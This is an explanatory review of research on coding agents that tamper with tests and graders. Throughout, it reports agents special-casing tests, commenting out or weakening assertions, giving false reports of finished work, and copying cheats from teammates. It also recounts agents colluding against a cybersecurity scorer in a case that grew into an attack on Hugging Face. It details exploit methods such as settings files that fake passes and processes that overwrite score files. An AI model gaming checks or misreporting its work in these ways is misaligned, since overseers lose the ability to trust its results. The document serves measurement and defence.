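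Models can also learn to cheat from the examples they are trained to imitate. In *Countdown-Code*, researchers trained open models on solutions written by another model. The models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the examples contained cheating, and later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. Developers often train new models on an earlier model's successful solutions, so if a weak grader passes a few cheats, later models can learn to cheat too.

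Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Rogero describes a remedy from Anthropic called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that cheats is then following its instructions instead of learning to ignore them. Inoculation prompting reduced the deception and sabotage, but it has known gaps, and researchers do not fully understand why it works.

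### How cheating spreads between agents

Hu and colleagues then used two of their trained models as teammates for other models. Each of these other models wrote programs using several examples from a cheating teammate, all of which had passed the weak grader on other tasks. With ten examples that used the settings-file trick, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%. GPT-5.5 almost never did, but when it could revise its programs using the test results, it cheated in 25% of the cases that had initially failed.

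Models also copied the cheat more readily when it was the settings file than when it was code that abruptly stopped the tests. Hu and colleagues suggest this was because the file looked like normal test infrastructure, while the abrupt stop had no apparent connection with the task.

They also worked out when cheating should spread along a chain of agents, each learning from the last one's passing programs. Suppose a small share *x* of those programs are cheats, and each agent sees *k* of them. The chance of seeing a cheat is about *kx*. Let *θ* be the chance that an agent who sees one cheat copies it, so about *kxθ* of its attempts are new cheats. Let *u* be the share of attempts that pass when the agent has seen no cheats. Among the next set of passing programs, the share of cheats is then about *kxθ*/*u*. Each step therefore multiplies the share by

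*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

Cheating dies out if *R* is below 1 and grows, at least while it is still rare, if *R* is above 1. For example, suppose agents see five programs and copy a cheat 10% of the time. On easy tasks that they solve 80% of the time, *R* is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6. On hard tasks that they solve 30% of the time, it is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. In the experiments, cheating did grow along some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard tasks, as the copied code gathered more persuasive comments justifying the cheat.

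Vaid found that agents could pick up cheating from each other without special training. In teams of gpt-5.6-luna agents, each agent could open a shared record of the others' programs. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The agents may have learned a method from the record, taken the acceptance as permission, or both.

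To separate the two explanations, Vaid changed how the record labelled the same cheat. Agents copied it less often when the record marked it as rejected, and adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore mattered, but most agents still copied a rejected cheat, which suggests that seeing a working method mattered too. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

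Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate in the team chat worked best before the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. After a warning at that stage, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came later.

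The effect of seeing an accepted cheat mostly disappeared when a new agent took over. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent started the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

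## How often does it happen in real repositories and evaluation logs?

Researchers have looked for evidence of test tampering in GitHub pull requests and logs of benchmark runs, as well as in tasks built to tempt an agent. Those tasks cannot show how often an agent would tamper with tests in ordinary work. Pull requests show which changes reach real projects, but usually not the steps the agent took to make them. Benchmark logs do record those steps, but the agent is working on tasks set as a test.

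### How agents change tests in merged pull requests

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, October 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that did not. The traces included branch names, labels and author accounts. The pull requests came from 391 Java projects, each with at least ten of both kinds.

The researchers compared agents and humans within each project and allowed for the size of the change. In a typical project, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of human ones. Pooling all the projects hid this difference (60.1% for agents and 59.4% for humans) because agents did more of their work in projects where people change tests less often.

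Agents mostly added tests. They modified and deleted existing tests less often than humans did in pull requests of the same size. For example, in pull requests that changed only tests, 4.6% of the agent-supported ones deleted a test, compared with 8.1% of the human ones. If agents routinely deleted failing tests and reviewers accepted the changes, you might expect the agents' rate to be higher. But many deletions are legitimate, so agents could delete fewer tests than humans and still make more bad deletions.

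The study also found that, in a typical project, agent-supported pull requests removed or rewrote at least one assertion in 14.0% of the test methods (individual tests) they modified, compared with 13.9% for human pull requests. The odds ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.20. For agents, that interval corresponds to a rate between 1.8 percentage points lower and 1.9 points higher than for humans, so the study could have missed a difference of about one method in 50.

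This result does not show that agents and humans weaken tests equally often. The measure counts an assertion as removed if its exact code no longer appears in the test. In the earlier example, where a function should add two but adds one, replacing `func(3) == 5` with `func(3) == 4` would count as one removal and one addition. Changing 5 to 6 to meet a new requirement would count the same way. The measure would miss a marker that skips the whole test, because the assertion is still there, and it does not cover golden files or test settings. Milanese and colleagues warn that a rewritten assertion may be stronger than the old one and that an added one may be redundant.

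The researchers did measure one clear form of weakening, in which a test had an explicit check before the pull request and none afterwards. This happened to 458 (0.79%) of the test methods modified in agent-supported pull requests and 1,658 (0.49%) of those modified in human ones. The raw rate is higher for agents, but a few pull requests with many cases can skew it, since most had none. Agents clearly did this more often than humans in seven projects and clearly less often in none. Yet in the statistical model, the estimated rate for a typical project was far lower for agents. The researchers draw no conclusion about which group does it more. They also did not inspect the cases, some of which may be harmless because the checks were moved into a shared helper function.

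### Why another study found weak checks in 80% of patches

*Testing with Coding Agents* found that only 6.4% of the tests that agents added had no explicit check, compared with 10.6% of those that humans added. The study did not count checks inside helper functions, which the human-added tests called somewhat more often, and this may explain part of the gap.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. It examined 86,156 test-file patches from 33,596 agent-written pull requests and classified 80.2% of the patches as containing weak checks or none. A patch here is everything that one pull request changed in one file.

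Most of the apparent conflict comes from what the two studies counted.

| | Milanese and colleagues | Banik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One added test method | One pull request's changes to one test file |
| What counts | Any assertion, expected exception or check that a mock was called | A comparison with a value, or a check of an error, a type or contents |
| Pull requests | Merged only, Java | Merged and unmerged, many languages |
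| Projects | Median of 3 GitHub stars | At least 100 GitHub stars |
| Period | January 2025 to April 2026 | December 2024 to July 2025 |
| Human comparison | Within each project | None |
| Result | 6.4% have no explicit check | 80.2% have weak checks or none |

Banik and colleagues define a weak check broadly. If a test empties a shopping basket and then asserts `basket.isEmpty()`, it checks exactly the right thing, but they count a patch with only this kind of true-or-false assertion as weak. Milanese and colleagues count such a patch as having an explicit check.

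Banik and colleagues searched only the lines that a patch added. If an agent renames a variable in a test file with 50 strong assertions, the patch may add no assertions and so count as having no check, even though the file is as strong as before. The method also cannot detect deleted assertions, so a patch that only deletes all 50 would be counted the same way.

New files avoid this problem because the patch contains the whole file. The share of new files with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in the sample, so the overall figure depends heavily on one agent in one period. Codex's low rate in new files shows that edits to existing files cannot explain the whole difference between the studies. Other likely causes are the stricter definition of a strong check, the mix of languages and the older agents. Some files may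 also have held only helper code, since the researchers identified test files mainly by their names and folders. The published figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

The classifier also made mistakes, matching the human labels for 86.7% of the 384 patches that the researchers checked by hand. Even with a perfect classifier, 80.2% would not be a rate of tampering, because a weak check in a new test doesn't remove any existing protection. We also can't tell from this figure whether agents are worse than people, because there was no human comparison group.

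*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that a growing share of agents' pull requests include tests, but that merge rates are much the same with or without them. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

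One reason weakened tests are hard to find in real projects may be that some tests never run the changed code. Such tests will usually still pass, so an agent has little reason to weaken them. Where the tests don't run the changed code, re-scoring with the original tests would show little about the change, even if nobody had tampered with the tests.

### What CAISI found in its evaluation logs

CAISI's search of its own logs comes closer to counting cheating directly. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. One of their two categories, solution contamination, is improperly accessing information that reveals the answer, much like answer leakage. The other, grader gaming, is exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring, which includes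 special-casing and successful tampering.

According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three AI reviewers scored each log because there were too many for people to read. Each reviewer received the log, its original score, information about the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

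| Benchmark | What the models did | Category | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or special-cased the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

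Hamin and Edelman describe these percentages as lower bounds. The percentages include only cheating that led to a passing score, and they average over models that behaved differently. All the grader gaming behind the 0.2% figure for SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini. It had five cases, or 1.0% of its tasks, including the commented-out assertion described earlier. CAISI found no such cases for GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

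The much higher rate on CVE-Bench reflects the benchmark more than the models. In one task, the agent had to trap a server in an endless loop by sending a request written to exploit a particular software flaw. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was still responding, so the attempt passed. The benchmark had just 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them.

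On SWE-bench Verified, where the scoring system restores the original tests, all five models tried to edit the tests on at least one task. o4-mini did so most often, with eight recorded attempts. Less often, o3 tried to make the tests load a newer copy of the library that already contained the fix, which also failed. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes across its benchmarks. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and no guess succeeded. A low rate of successful tampering may therefore mean only that the grader was well protected.

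The search tool could also have missed cases. Human reviewers removed false alarms from the reported successes, but they did not read all the logs the tool did not flag. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheats on SWE-bench tasks. If CAISI's tool caught half, the true rate of successful grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified would be about 0.4% instead of 0.2%. That would still be low, but the logs come from models that are well out of date.

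### Audits of other benchmark runs

The Meerkat audit confirmed 28 task-level cases of cheating across six benchmarks. Because this is a count, it cannot be compared directly with CAISI's percentages.

The audit also found harnesses that gave models the answers. The model may then just be using the material it was given, and whoever built or configured the harness is responsible. As with any leaked answer, the score is still invalid as a measure of ability, and restoring the original tests would not fix that. An auditor who reads only what the model did could miss the problem, so the search has to include the instructions and files that the harness provided.

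*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, states that all four agent benchmarks it used allowed some form of cheating, such as finding the fix online or in the project's history. Poolside removed the leaked history, ran an AI judge over its evaluation logs, reviewed the results by hand and found no significant reward hacking. But the judge looked for those specific leaks, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models edited tests, and Poolside had an interest in a clean result.

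### What developers report

Kent Beck, who is known for test-driven development (writing a test before the code that passes it), recalls an agent that reported progress after commenting out tests. In *Augmented Coding with Kent Beck*, an interview on the podcast o11ycast, he says he had not been checking the agent's changes often enough and, of the missing tests, "I don't even know how long I didn't notice it". He compares one agent's summaries of its work to press releases and wants a separate agent to list what actually changed.

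In *Persistent Prompting*, Beck (2025) lists instructions he is tired of repeating to his agent, including one never to delete tests. *Agentic coding and agentic software testing go together* reports that another developer's teams saw an agent change test code to make the tests easier to pass.

These accounts are good evidence that tampering happens outside experiments and that an experienced programmer can overlook it, but they cannot show how often it happens. People are more likely to remember and describe a deleted test than an uneventful session, and Beck cares about tests more than most programmers do.

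Records of real coding sessions can partly correct for selective memory. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions for problems that developers had objected to, and found 16,118. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a feature was finished when it did not run. The categories overlap, and none is specific to tests. Broken instructions would include both an agent deleting a test after being told not to and an agent asking for confirmation after being told to stop.

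The method also depends on the developer noticing the problem. Beck's missing tests would not have appeared in such a study until he noticed they were gone and complained. Developers noticed fewer problems per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of those problems were violated instructions and false reports.

### What these records leave out

Much of what an agent does never reaches a pull request. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions and found that only 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits. Developers chose not to keep most of the rest. An agent may also skip a test while it works and restore it before committing. Milanese and colleagues compared each project just before and just after the merge, so they could not see edits that were undone earlier.

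Merged pull requests also understate how often agents tamper with tests, because reviewers reject some of the tampering. Suppose agents weaken a test in 3% of their pull requests, and reviewers reject two-thirds of those but accept all the others. The rate among merged pull requests would be about 1%, which is the relevant figure for the quality of the finished software. That rate also depends on how careful the reviewers are, so two projects with the same agent could have quite different rates.

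The studies also rely mostly on public code. Baumann and colleagues and Tang and colleagues studied sessions from developers who made their logs public, and both groups warn that these developers are early adopters. Companies' private projects may have stricter reviews, or more pressure to finish a change. Even in public projects, some agents leave no trace, so their work ends up in the human comparison group.

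AI judges can search thousands of logs, but when tampering is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of their flags wrong. Suppose agents tamper in 1 of every 500 runs, and a judge catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs, it would flag 20 real cases and about 100 honest ones. Tang and colleagues also ran into false positives. Their first search produced 29,896 possible problems, and a second AI check rejected 46% of them, often because the developer had never objected or the log did not show everything the agent had done. People reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% to be real.

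No published study appears to measure the share of merged agent changes that weaken a test. The nearest figure is the 0.79% of modified test methods that lost their last explicit check. It may be too high because some of those checks could have moved elsewhere, or too low because a test can keep an assertion and still become much weaker. It also doesn't count pull requests, each of which can change dozens of test methods. The 14.0% of methods with a removed or rewritten assertion is a rough upper limit on how often such edits weaken tests in a typical project, but it includes every legitimate update.

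To narrow this range, researchers could take a random sample of merged pull requests that changed existing tests, some by agents and some by humans, and run the new code against the original tests. Reviewers could then check each failure against the written requirement without knowing who wrote the change. They would also need to read the edits to tests whose original versions still pass, because a weakened test may miss a bug that a later change introduces and the original test would have caught.

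## Does locking the grader work, and what does it cost?

A team can protect its grader without knowing how often agents tamper with it. The weakest protection is an instruction not to edit the grader. File permissions can make an edit fail, and restoring the original files before scoring undoes any edit that succeeded. The strongest protection is to score the code in an environment the agent has never worked in.

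### An instruction not to edit

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, March 2026) is a small project in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a language model. The agent edits one file, `train.py`, which contains the model and the training loop. Another file, `prepare.py`, contains the evaluation code, and the README marks it "do not modify". Each experiment trains for exactly five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

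This layout makes the agent's work easy to check. If `prepare.py` appears in the diff, the agent broke the rule, and the owner can restore the original and rerun the experiment. The fixed training time is also part of the grader, since the agent could otherwise raise its score just by training longer. The drawback, Karpathy notes, is that results from different computers are not comparable.

But the rule is only a request. The README suggests that users "disable all permissions" when they start the agent, presumably meaning the prompts that ask a person to approve each action. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the project, the agent commits each change that improves the score and reverts the rest. If the agent made the evaluation easier, the loop would keep that edit and use it to score every later experiment. Making `prepare.py` read-only would not fully solve the problem,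 because `train.py` calls the evaluation code and could report a false number.

Instructions do change what agents do, but not reliably, as ImpossibleBench showed.

### File permissions

A team can enforce the rule by running the agent under a user account without permission to change the tests. Read-only tests stopped agents from editing them in ImpossibleBench, but the agents could still cheat in other ways. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations on graphics chips, also stops the agent's account from reading the reference solutions and the scoring code. Before the agent starts, the benchmark's harness confirms that the block works.

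That check is worthwhile because permissions are easy to get wrong. On Linux, someone who can write to a folder can usually delete a read-only file in it and create a new one with the same name. An agent with administrator rights can change the permissions back.

Permissions on the agent's account also don't limit what the agent's code can do when the grader runs it for testing. If the code runs with the grader's rights, it can change anything the grader can. *GPUPhysBench* therefore restores the fixed parts of the starter code before scoring and rebuilds the program in a clean directory, ignoring any compiled version the agent left.

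### Locking the score and the data separately

In *RewardHackingAgents* (March 2026), Atinafu and Cohen tested two of these protections, separately and together. Agents had to improve a machine learning program for one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images, or telling whether a sentence is positive or negative. They could propose edits to any file in their workspace, including the evaluation script.

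Each run has a reported metric, *S*(*c*₁, *g*₁), from the evaluation script as the agent left it, and a true metric, *S*(*c*₁, *g*₀), from a reference script. When scoring is locked, a clean copy of the evaluation code outside the workspace calculates the true metric, and the system reports that number whatever the agent did to its own script.

The other protection denies the training program access to the test data. Atinafu and Cohen tried all four combinations of the two protections, first against scripted attacks that included both tampering and leakage. They ran the attacks 120 times per combination for each of two language models, and the results were identical for both models. They then let agents work normally, with a prompt that asked for a better metric and did not mention tampering.

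| Scoring code | Test data during training | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Ordinary runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable | Readable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked | Readable | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Editable | Denied | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Locked | Denied | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only both protections together stopped the scripted attacks completely. This follows almost directly from the design, since a clean copy of the scoring code is unaffected by edits to another copy and doesn't affect what the training program reads. The experiment confirms that the protections work as intended against these attacks, but repeating the same script 120 times cannot show how well they would work against a different attack.

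In the ordinary runs, the agents never read the test data during training, but they tried to change the evaluation in half the runs. When scoring was editable, the reported metric was often well above the true one. None of the attempts succeeded when scoring was locked.

The 50% figure combines two agent set-ups, "naive" and "instruction", with 120 runs each per combination and model. The paper gives the rate as 0.5 for both models and does not report the set-ups separately, so one of them may account for all the tampering. If one set-up edited the evaluation script in every run and the other never did, the overall rate would be exactly 50%. Without such a split, it would be quite a coincidence for two models of very different size to reach the same rate, though rounding could hide a small difference.

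Both models were also small and old. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and the version of Qwen has 7 billion and dates from 2024. With these models and only three tasks, the result is weak evidence of how often a current agent would tamper with an evaluation script.

Locking the scoring code increased the median running time of ordinary runs by about 25% to 31%. Denying access to the test data without locking the scoring code added a few per cent. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger overhead to extra evaluations and checks when agents edit the workspace. These were short jobs, and a fixed amount of extra checking would be a smaller share of a training run that lasts days.

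The system that blocks and records file access runs inside the training program, so it can miss a file that the program reads by launching another program. Atinafu and Cohen suggest enforcing the file-access rules in the operating system instead.

### How SWE-bench restores its tests

After the agent finishes, the SWE-bench harness applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project. It then copies in the official test files, including tests the agent has not seen, overwriting any edits the agent made to those files.

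The result depends on two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass with the official fix, so they show whether the agent repaired the bug. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the repair, so they show whether the agent broke anything else. The agent has solved the task only if every test in both groups passes.

Locking the grader works well against the most obvious kind of tampering. *FrogNano* searched its small agent's runs on SWE-bench Verified for suspicious actions, such as edits to test files, and flagged 21.3% of the runs. A majority vote of three AI judges confirmed attempted reward hacking in 2.5% of runs, mostly by weakening the tests that decided the score, but none of the attempts worked.

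However, the harness resets only the files included in the official fix's test changes. A test runner reads many other files, including settings files that it loads automatically. If an agent adds a settings file, the harness has no original version to restore, and the file can change how the runner reports results. The harness also reads the verdict from a test log produced in the same environment that runs the agent's code.

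*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent searches a benchmark for ways to get a high score without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench, adding one nine-line file made almost every task pass. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks it audited. These results show what an agent could do if it looked for such flaws, but not how often agents do so during ordinary evaluations.

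The researchers had another coding agent repair each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The first round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a command-line environment, remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame their basic design, which lets the agent's code influence the environment where it is scored, and argue that such benchmarks need to be redesigned.

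Repairs were more successful on four benchmarks with better isolation: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. After up to three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. A stronger auditor might still find exploits in those two.

*AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of formal mathematics, avoids the risk of an incomplete reset list by listing which of the agent's files to keep. Its harness copies one file and one folder from the agent into a clean copy of the workspace. Everything else, including the build settings, comes from the clean copy, so any settings file the agent adds elsewhere is left behind. This is easy when the agent's task is to write a proof in a known place, but a change to an ordinary program might involve dozens of files, including settings that also affect the tests.

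### Scoring in a separate environment

Copying the agent's work into a separate environment for grading leaves behind any altered tools and running programs. The new environment still has to run the agent's code, so a careful grader treats that code as hostile. For example, the benchmark in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same project. After every request, a separate container (an isolated environment with its own files and software) grades a copy of the project.

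The verifier, the grading program, rebuilds the software from its source code and ignores any finished program the agent left. It runs the result under an unprivileged account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score. Before calculating the score, it stops any processes the agent's code started.

An agent could also try to stop the tests from running, so the verifier gives a score of zero if the build fails, a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or grading takes too long.

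Some tasks use official test suites, which are public, so an agent might have memorised the expected answers. For these tasks, the verifier adds altered versions of the tests. In the Ethereum (blockchain) tasks, it changes the account balances and the limits on computation, which changes the correct outputs. Programs that return memorised answers then fail, as do some that special-case the public tests.

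Zeng and colleagues found several of these weaknesses by attacking early versions of their own verifiers.

| Attack | Result before the repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrote the file containing the score | Passed | The score travels through a channel the agent cannot write to |
| A fake test component reported every test as passing | Passed | The verifier loads its own test runner first |
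| A program read the expected outputs from the disk | Passed 62 of 133 tests | Only the administrator account can read them |
| A function stored its answers and reused them when an input came up again | Looked 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution | The input changes on every timed call |

The first attack needs no access to the tests. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, guards against something similar by taking the grade directly from the grader's output instead of from a file the agent could change. It also checks the grader program's fingerprint against the published release and records suspicious signs, such as altered system software or a starting commit dated after the run began. This record lets a person investigate even a failed attempt.

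Agents can also target a separate scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark collaborated on ways to fool or tamper with its automated scorer, and that this effort grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Keeping the verdict away from the agent's code

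A clean container can still give a false result if the agent's own changes interfere with grading. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a run on Terminal-Bench 3 in which the submitted source code switched off a check that the verifier relied on. The verifier rebuilt the project from scratch, as it should, but still gave the submission full marks.

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, cite another attempt to harden verifiers in clean containers. The strongest attacker who could read the verifier's code still succeeded in 63% of attempts. Their own system, SplitBench, separates running the tests from judging the results. In one of its tasks, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every other letter, gives `"ace"`. An ordinary test would run the expression and check the answer in the same environment. SplitBench divides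 the work:

1. It copies the files the agent changed into a fresh environment with no internet access. The copy leaves out the agent's edits to test files.
2. A small program there runs `"abcdef"[::2]` and returns the output, without knowing what the answer should be.
3. A trusted program outside that environment compares the output with `"ace"` and decides whether the test passes.

If the agent's code takes over the test environment and reports that all tests passed, the report has no effect, because the trusted program is waiting for an answer and the agent's code has to produce `"ace"` itself. Each test or group of related tests also gets its own fresh environment. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent writes a program that works in both Python and C. The original grader runs both versions in the same environment, so the Python version could replace the C version with a program that prints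 the expected answer. SplitBench runs them in separate environments.

AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, to SplitBench and wrote 429 attacks in the process. The original graders accepted 230 of the attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but that result was guaranteed because the researchers admitted a converted task only if it rejected its attacks.

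A later trial is better evidence. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the grading code except the expected answers and asked it to pass each task without solving it. SplitBench rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts (75%). Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, five used answers that were already public, and one relied on a conversion mistake, a comment in the grading code that gave away the answer.

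In the remaining three, the agent's code took over the program that collects the outputs and supplied the right values without doing the work. One task, for example, was to make a library reject header values containing line breaks. The agent left the library unchanged and replaced the function that reports the result with one that looked for a line break and reported a rejection if it found one. SplitBench checks that an answer is right but cannot check how the code produced it.

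None of the 42 passes came from a flaw in SplitBench itself. However, the test did not cover every possible attack, because the instructions forbade the attacker from escaping its container or attacking the network controls, and the model's own safeguards stopped another 12 attempts.

Harbor, the framework that both benchmarks use, has since added a simpler protection, the Rewardkit Worker, which runs the submitted code under an unprivileged account inside the verifier's container. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the expected answers stay in the same container, protected by file permissions, and that each task's author must opt in. The Worker is easier to add to an existing task, but it gives less protection if the agent's code gains administrator rights.

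### The price of a stronger lock

Building a stronger grader can be fairly cheap. Converting a task to SplitBench cost a median of about $10 in AI use and took just under two hours. All 180 conversions together cost about $3,000. But a reviewing agent found problems in 173 of them before approving them, including security problems in 67. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review each conversion unless the benchmark goes through an attack campaign like theirs.

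The agents hardly slowed down under SplitBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took a median of 157 seconds per attempt, compared with 152 under the original system, and GPT-6.1 Sol took 280 seconds, compared with 279. These times exclude grading, so they do not contradict the larger overhead in RewardHackingAgents.

A locked grader may also reject good work. To check for this, the original grader and SplitBench were run on the same files, and they agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In 12, the agent had changed test files to fit its own code or added tests that did not compile, which affected the original grader but not SplitBench.

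The comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench rejected without grading. They contained symbolic links (files that point to other files), which two of the conversions should have allowed for but didn't. Every extra restriction on what the agent may submit can introduce this kind of mistake.

A strict lock does not suit every task. Of the 22 tasks that the agents did not convert, 14 needed something SplitBench does not support, such as a service that keeps running, special system privileges or a speed target. A speed test is hard to protect because the agent's code controls the environment where the clock runs. Multi-step SWE grades speed with its own timing program and changing inputs, but this requires trusting more of what happens in that environment.

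SplitBench compromises on regression tests, which check that existing features still work. A project can have thousands of them, and rewriting each one would take a lot of work, so in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the original test runner's report on them. An agent could forge that report to hide damage to an existing feature, though it would still have to pass the separately judged tests of the new feature.

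Repairing many existing graders is a large job. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models were told to look for reward hacks in 1,860 command-line tasks. They found at least one in 409, or 22%. The paper stresses that repairs must also be checked against legitimate solutions, because a verifier can become harder to hack by rejecting correct work. Zeng and colleagues test each new check against a reference solution, which catches the worst mistakes but may miss a check that rejects a different correct approach.

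An ordinary software team can get much of the benefit by having its server take the tests and their settings from the main branch instead of the agent's version. This needs little new equipment, but it slows legitimate test changes. If an agent fixes a bug and corrects an outdated test in the same pull request, the server will keep running the old test and reporting a failure until someone approves the correction.

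## What can a fixed grader still miss?

Locking a grader also preserves its weaknesses. Most attacks that got past SplitBench exploited weak tests carried over from the original benchmarks. Re-scoring with the original grader would not expose these attacks, because the score covers only what the original tests check.

### Visible tests that are too narrow

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench (May 2026) to measure how far a score on visible tests overstates the quality of a program. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete program from a written specification and some starter code. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

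The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out query may do all three at once. The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

They argue that the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification, so a program that truly meets it should have a gap of zero.

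In about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. According to the paper's abstract, the gap between the two grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the main text, the figure is 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. At that rate, the gap in bad runs would be about 50 points larger for the kernel than for the JSON parser. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21).

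Four of the programs show how differently such a gap can arise.

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made of a 2,900-line table of answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real compiler from an earlier step of the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database that handles each feature separately | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, developed with other tests | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

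The first program plainly special-cases the tests. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup table instead of the real compiler.

By contrast, the agent that wrote the database produced separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and these parts did not share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate reward hacking. They inspected a range of programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures like the database's were much more common.

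Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and held-out test scores, which the researchers interpret as more reward hacking. But a less skilled programmer would produce the same pattern without trying to game the tests. An agent can see which visible tests fail and keep working until they pass. It can't do this with held-out tests, so any agent that makes mistakes will tend to do better on the visible ones. We can't tell from the two scores how much of the gap comes from gaming and how much from lack of skill.

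Claude's C Compiler supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs, and never worked on SpecBench's tests, so the compiler's gap cannot come from gaming the visible ones. The gap came almost entirely from invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The collection used in development contained only valid programs, so it never exposed this weakness. The median gap for autonomous agents on the same task was much larger, at 55 points, but Claude's C Compiler was probably also better than most of their compilers.

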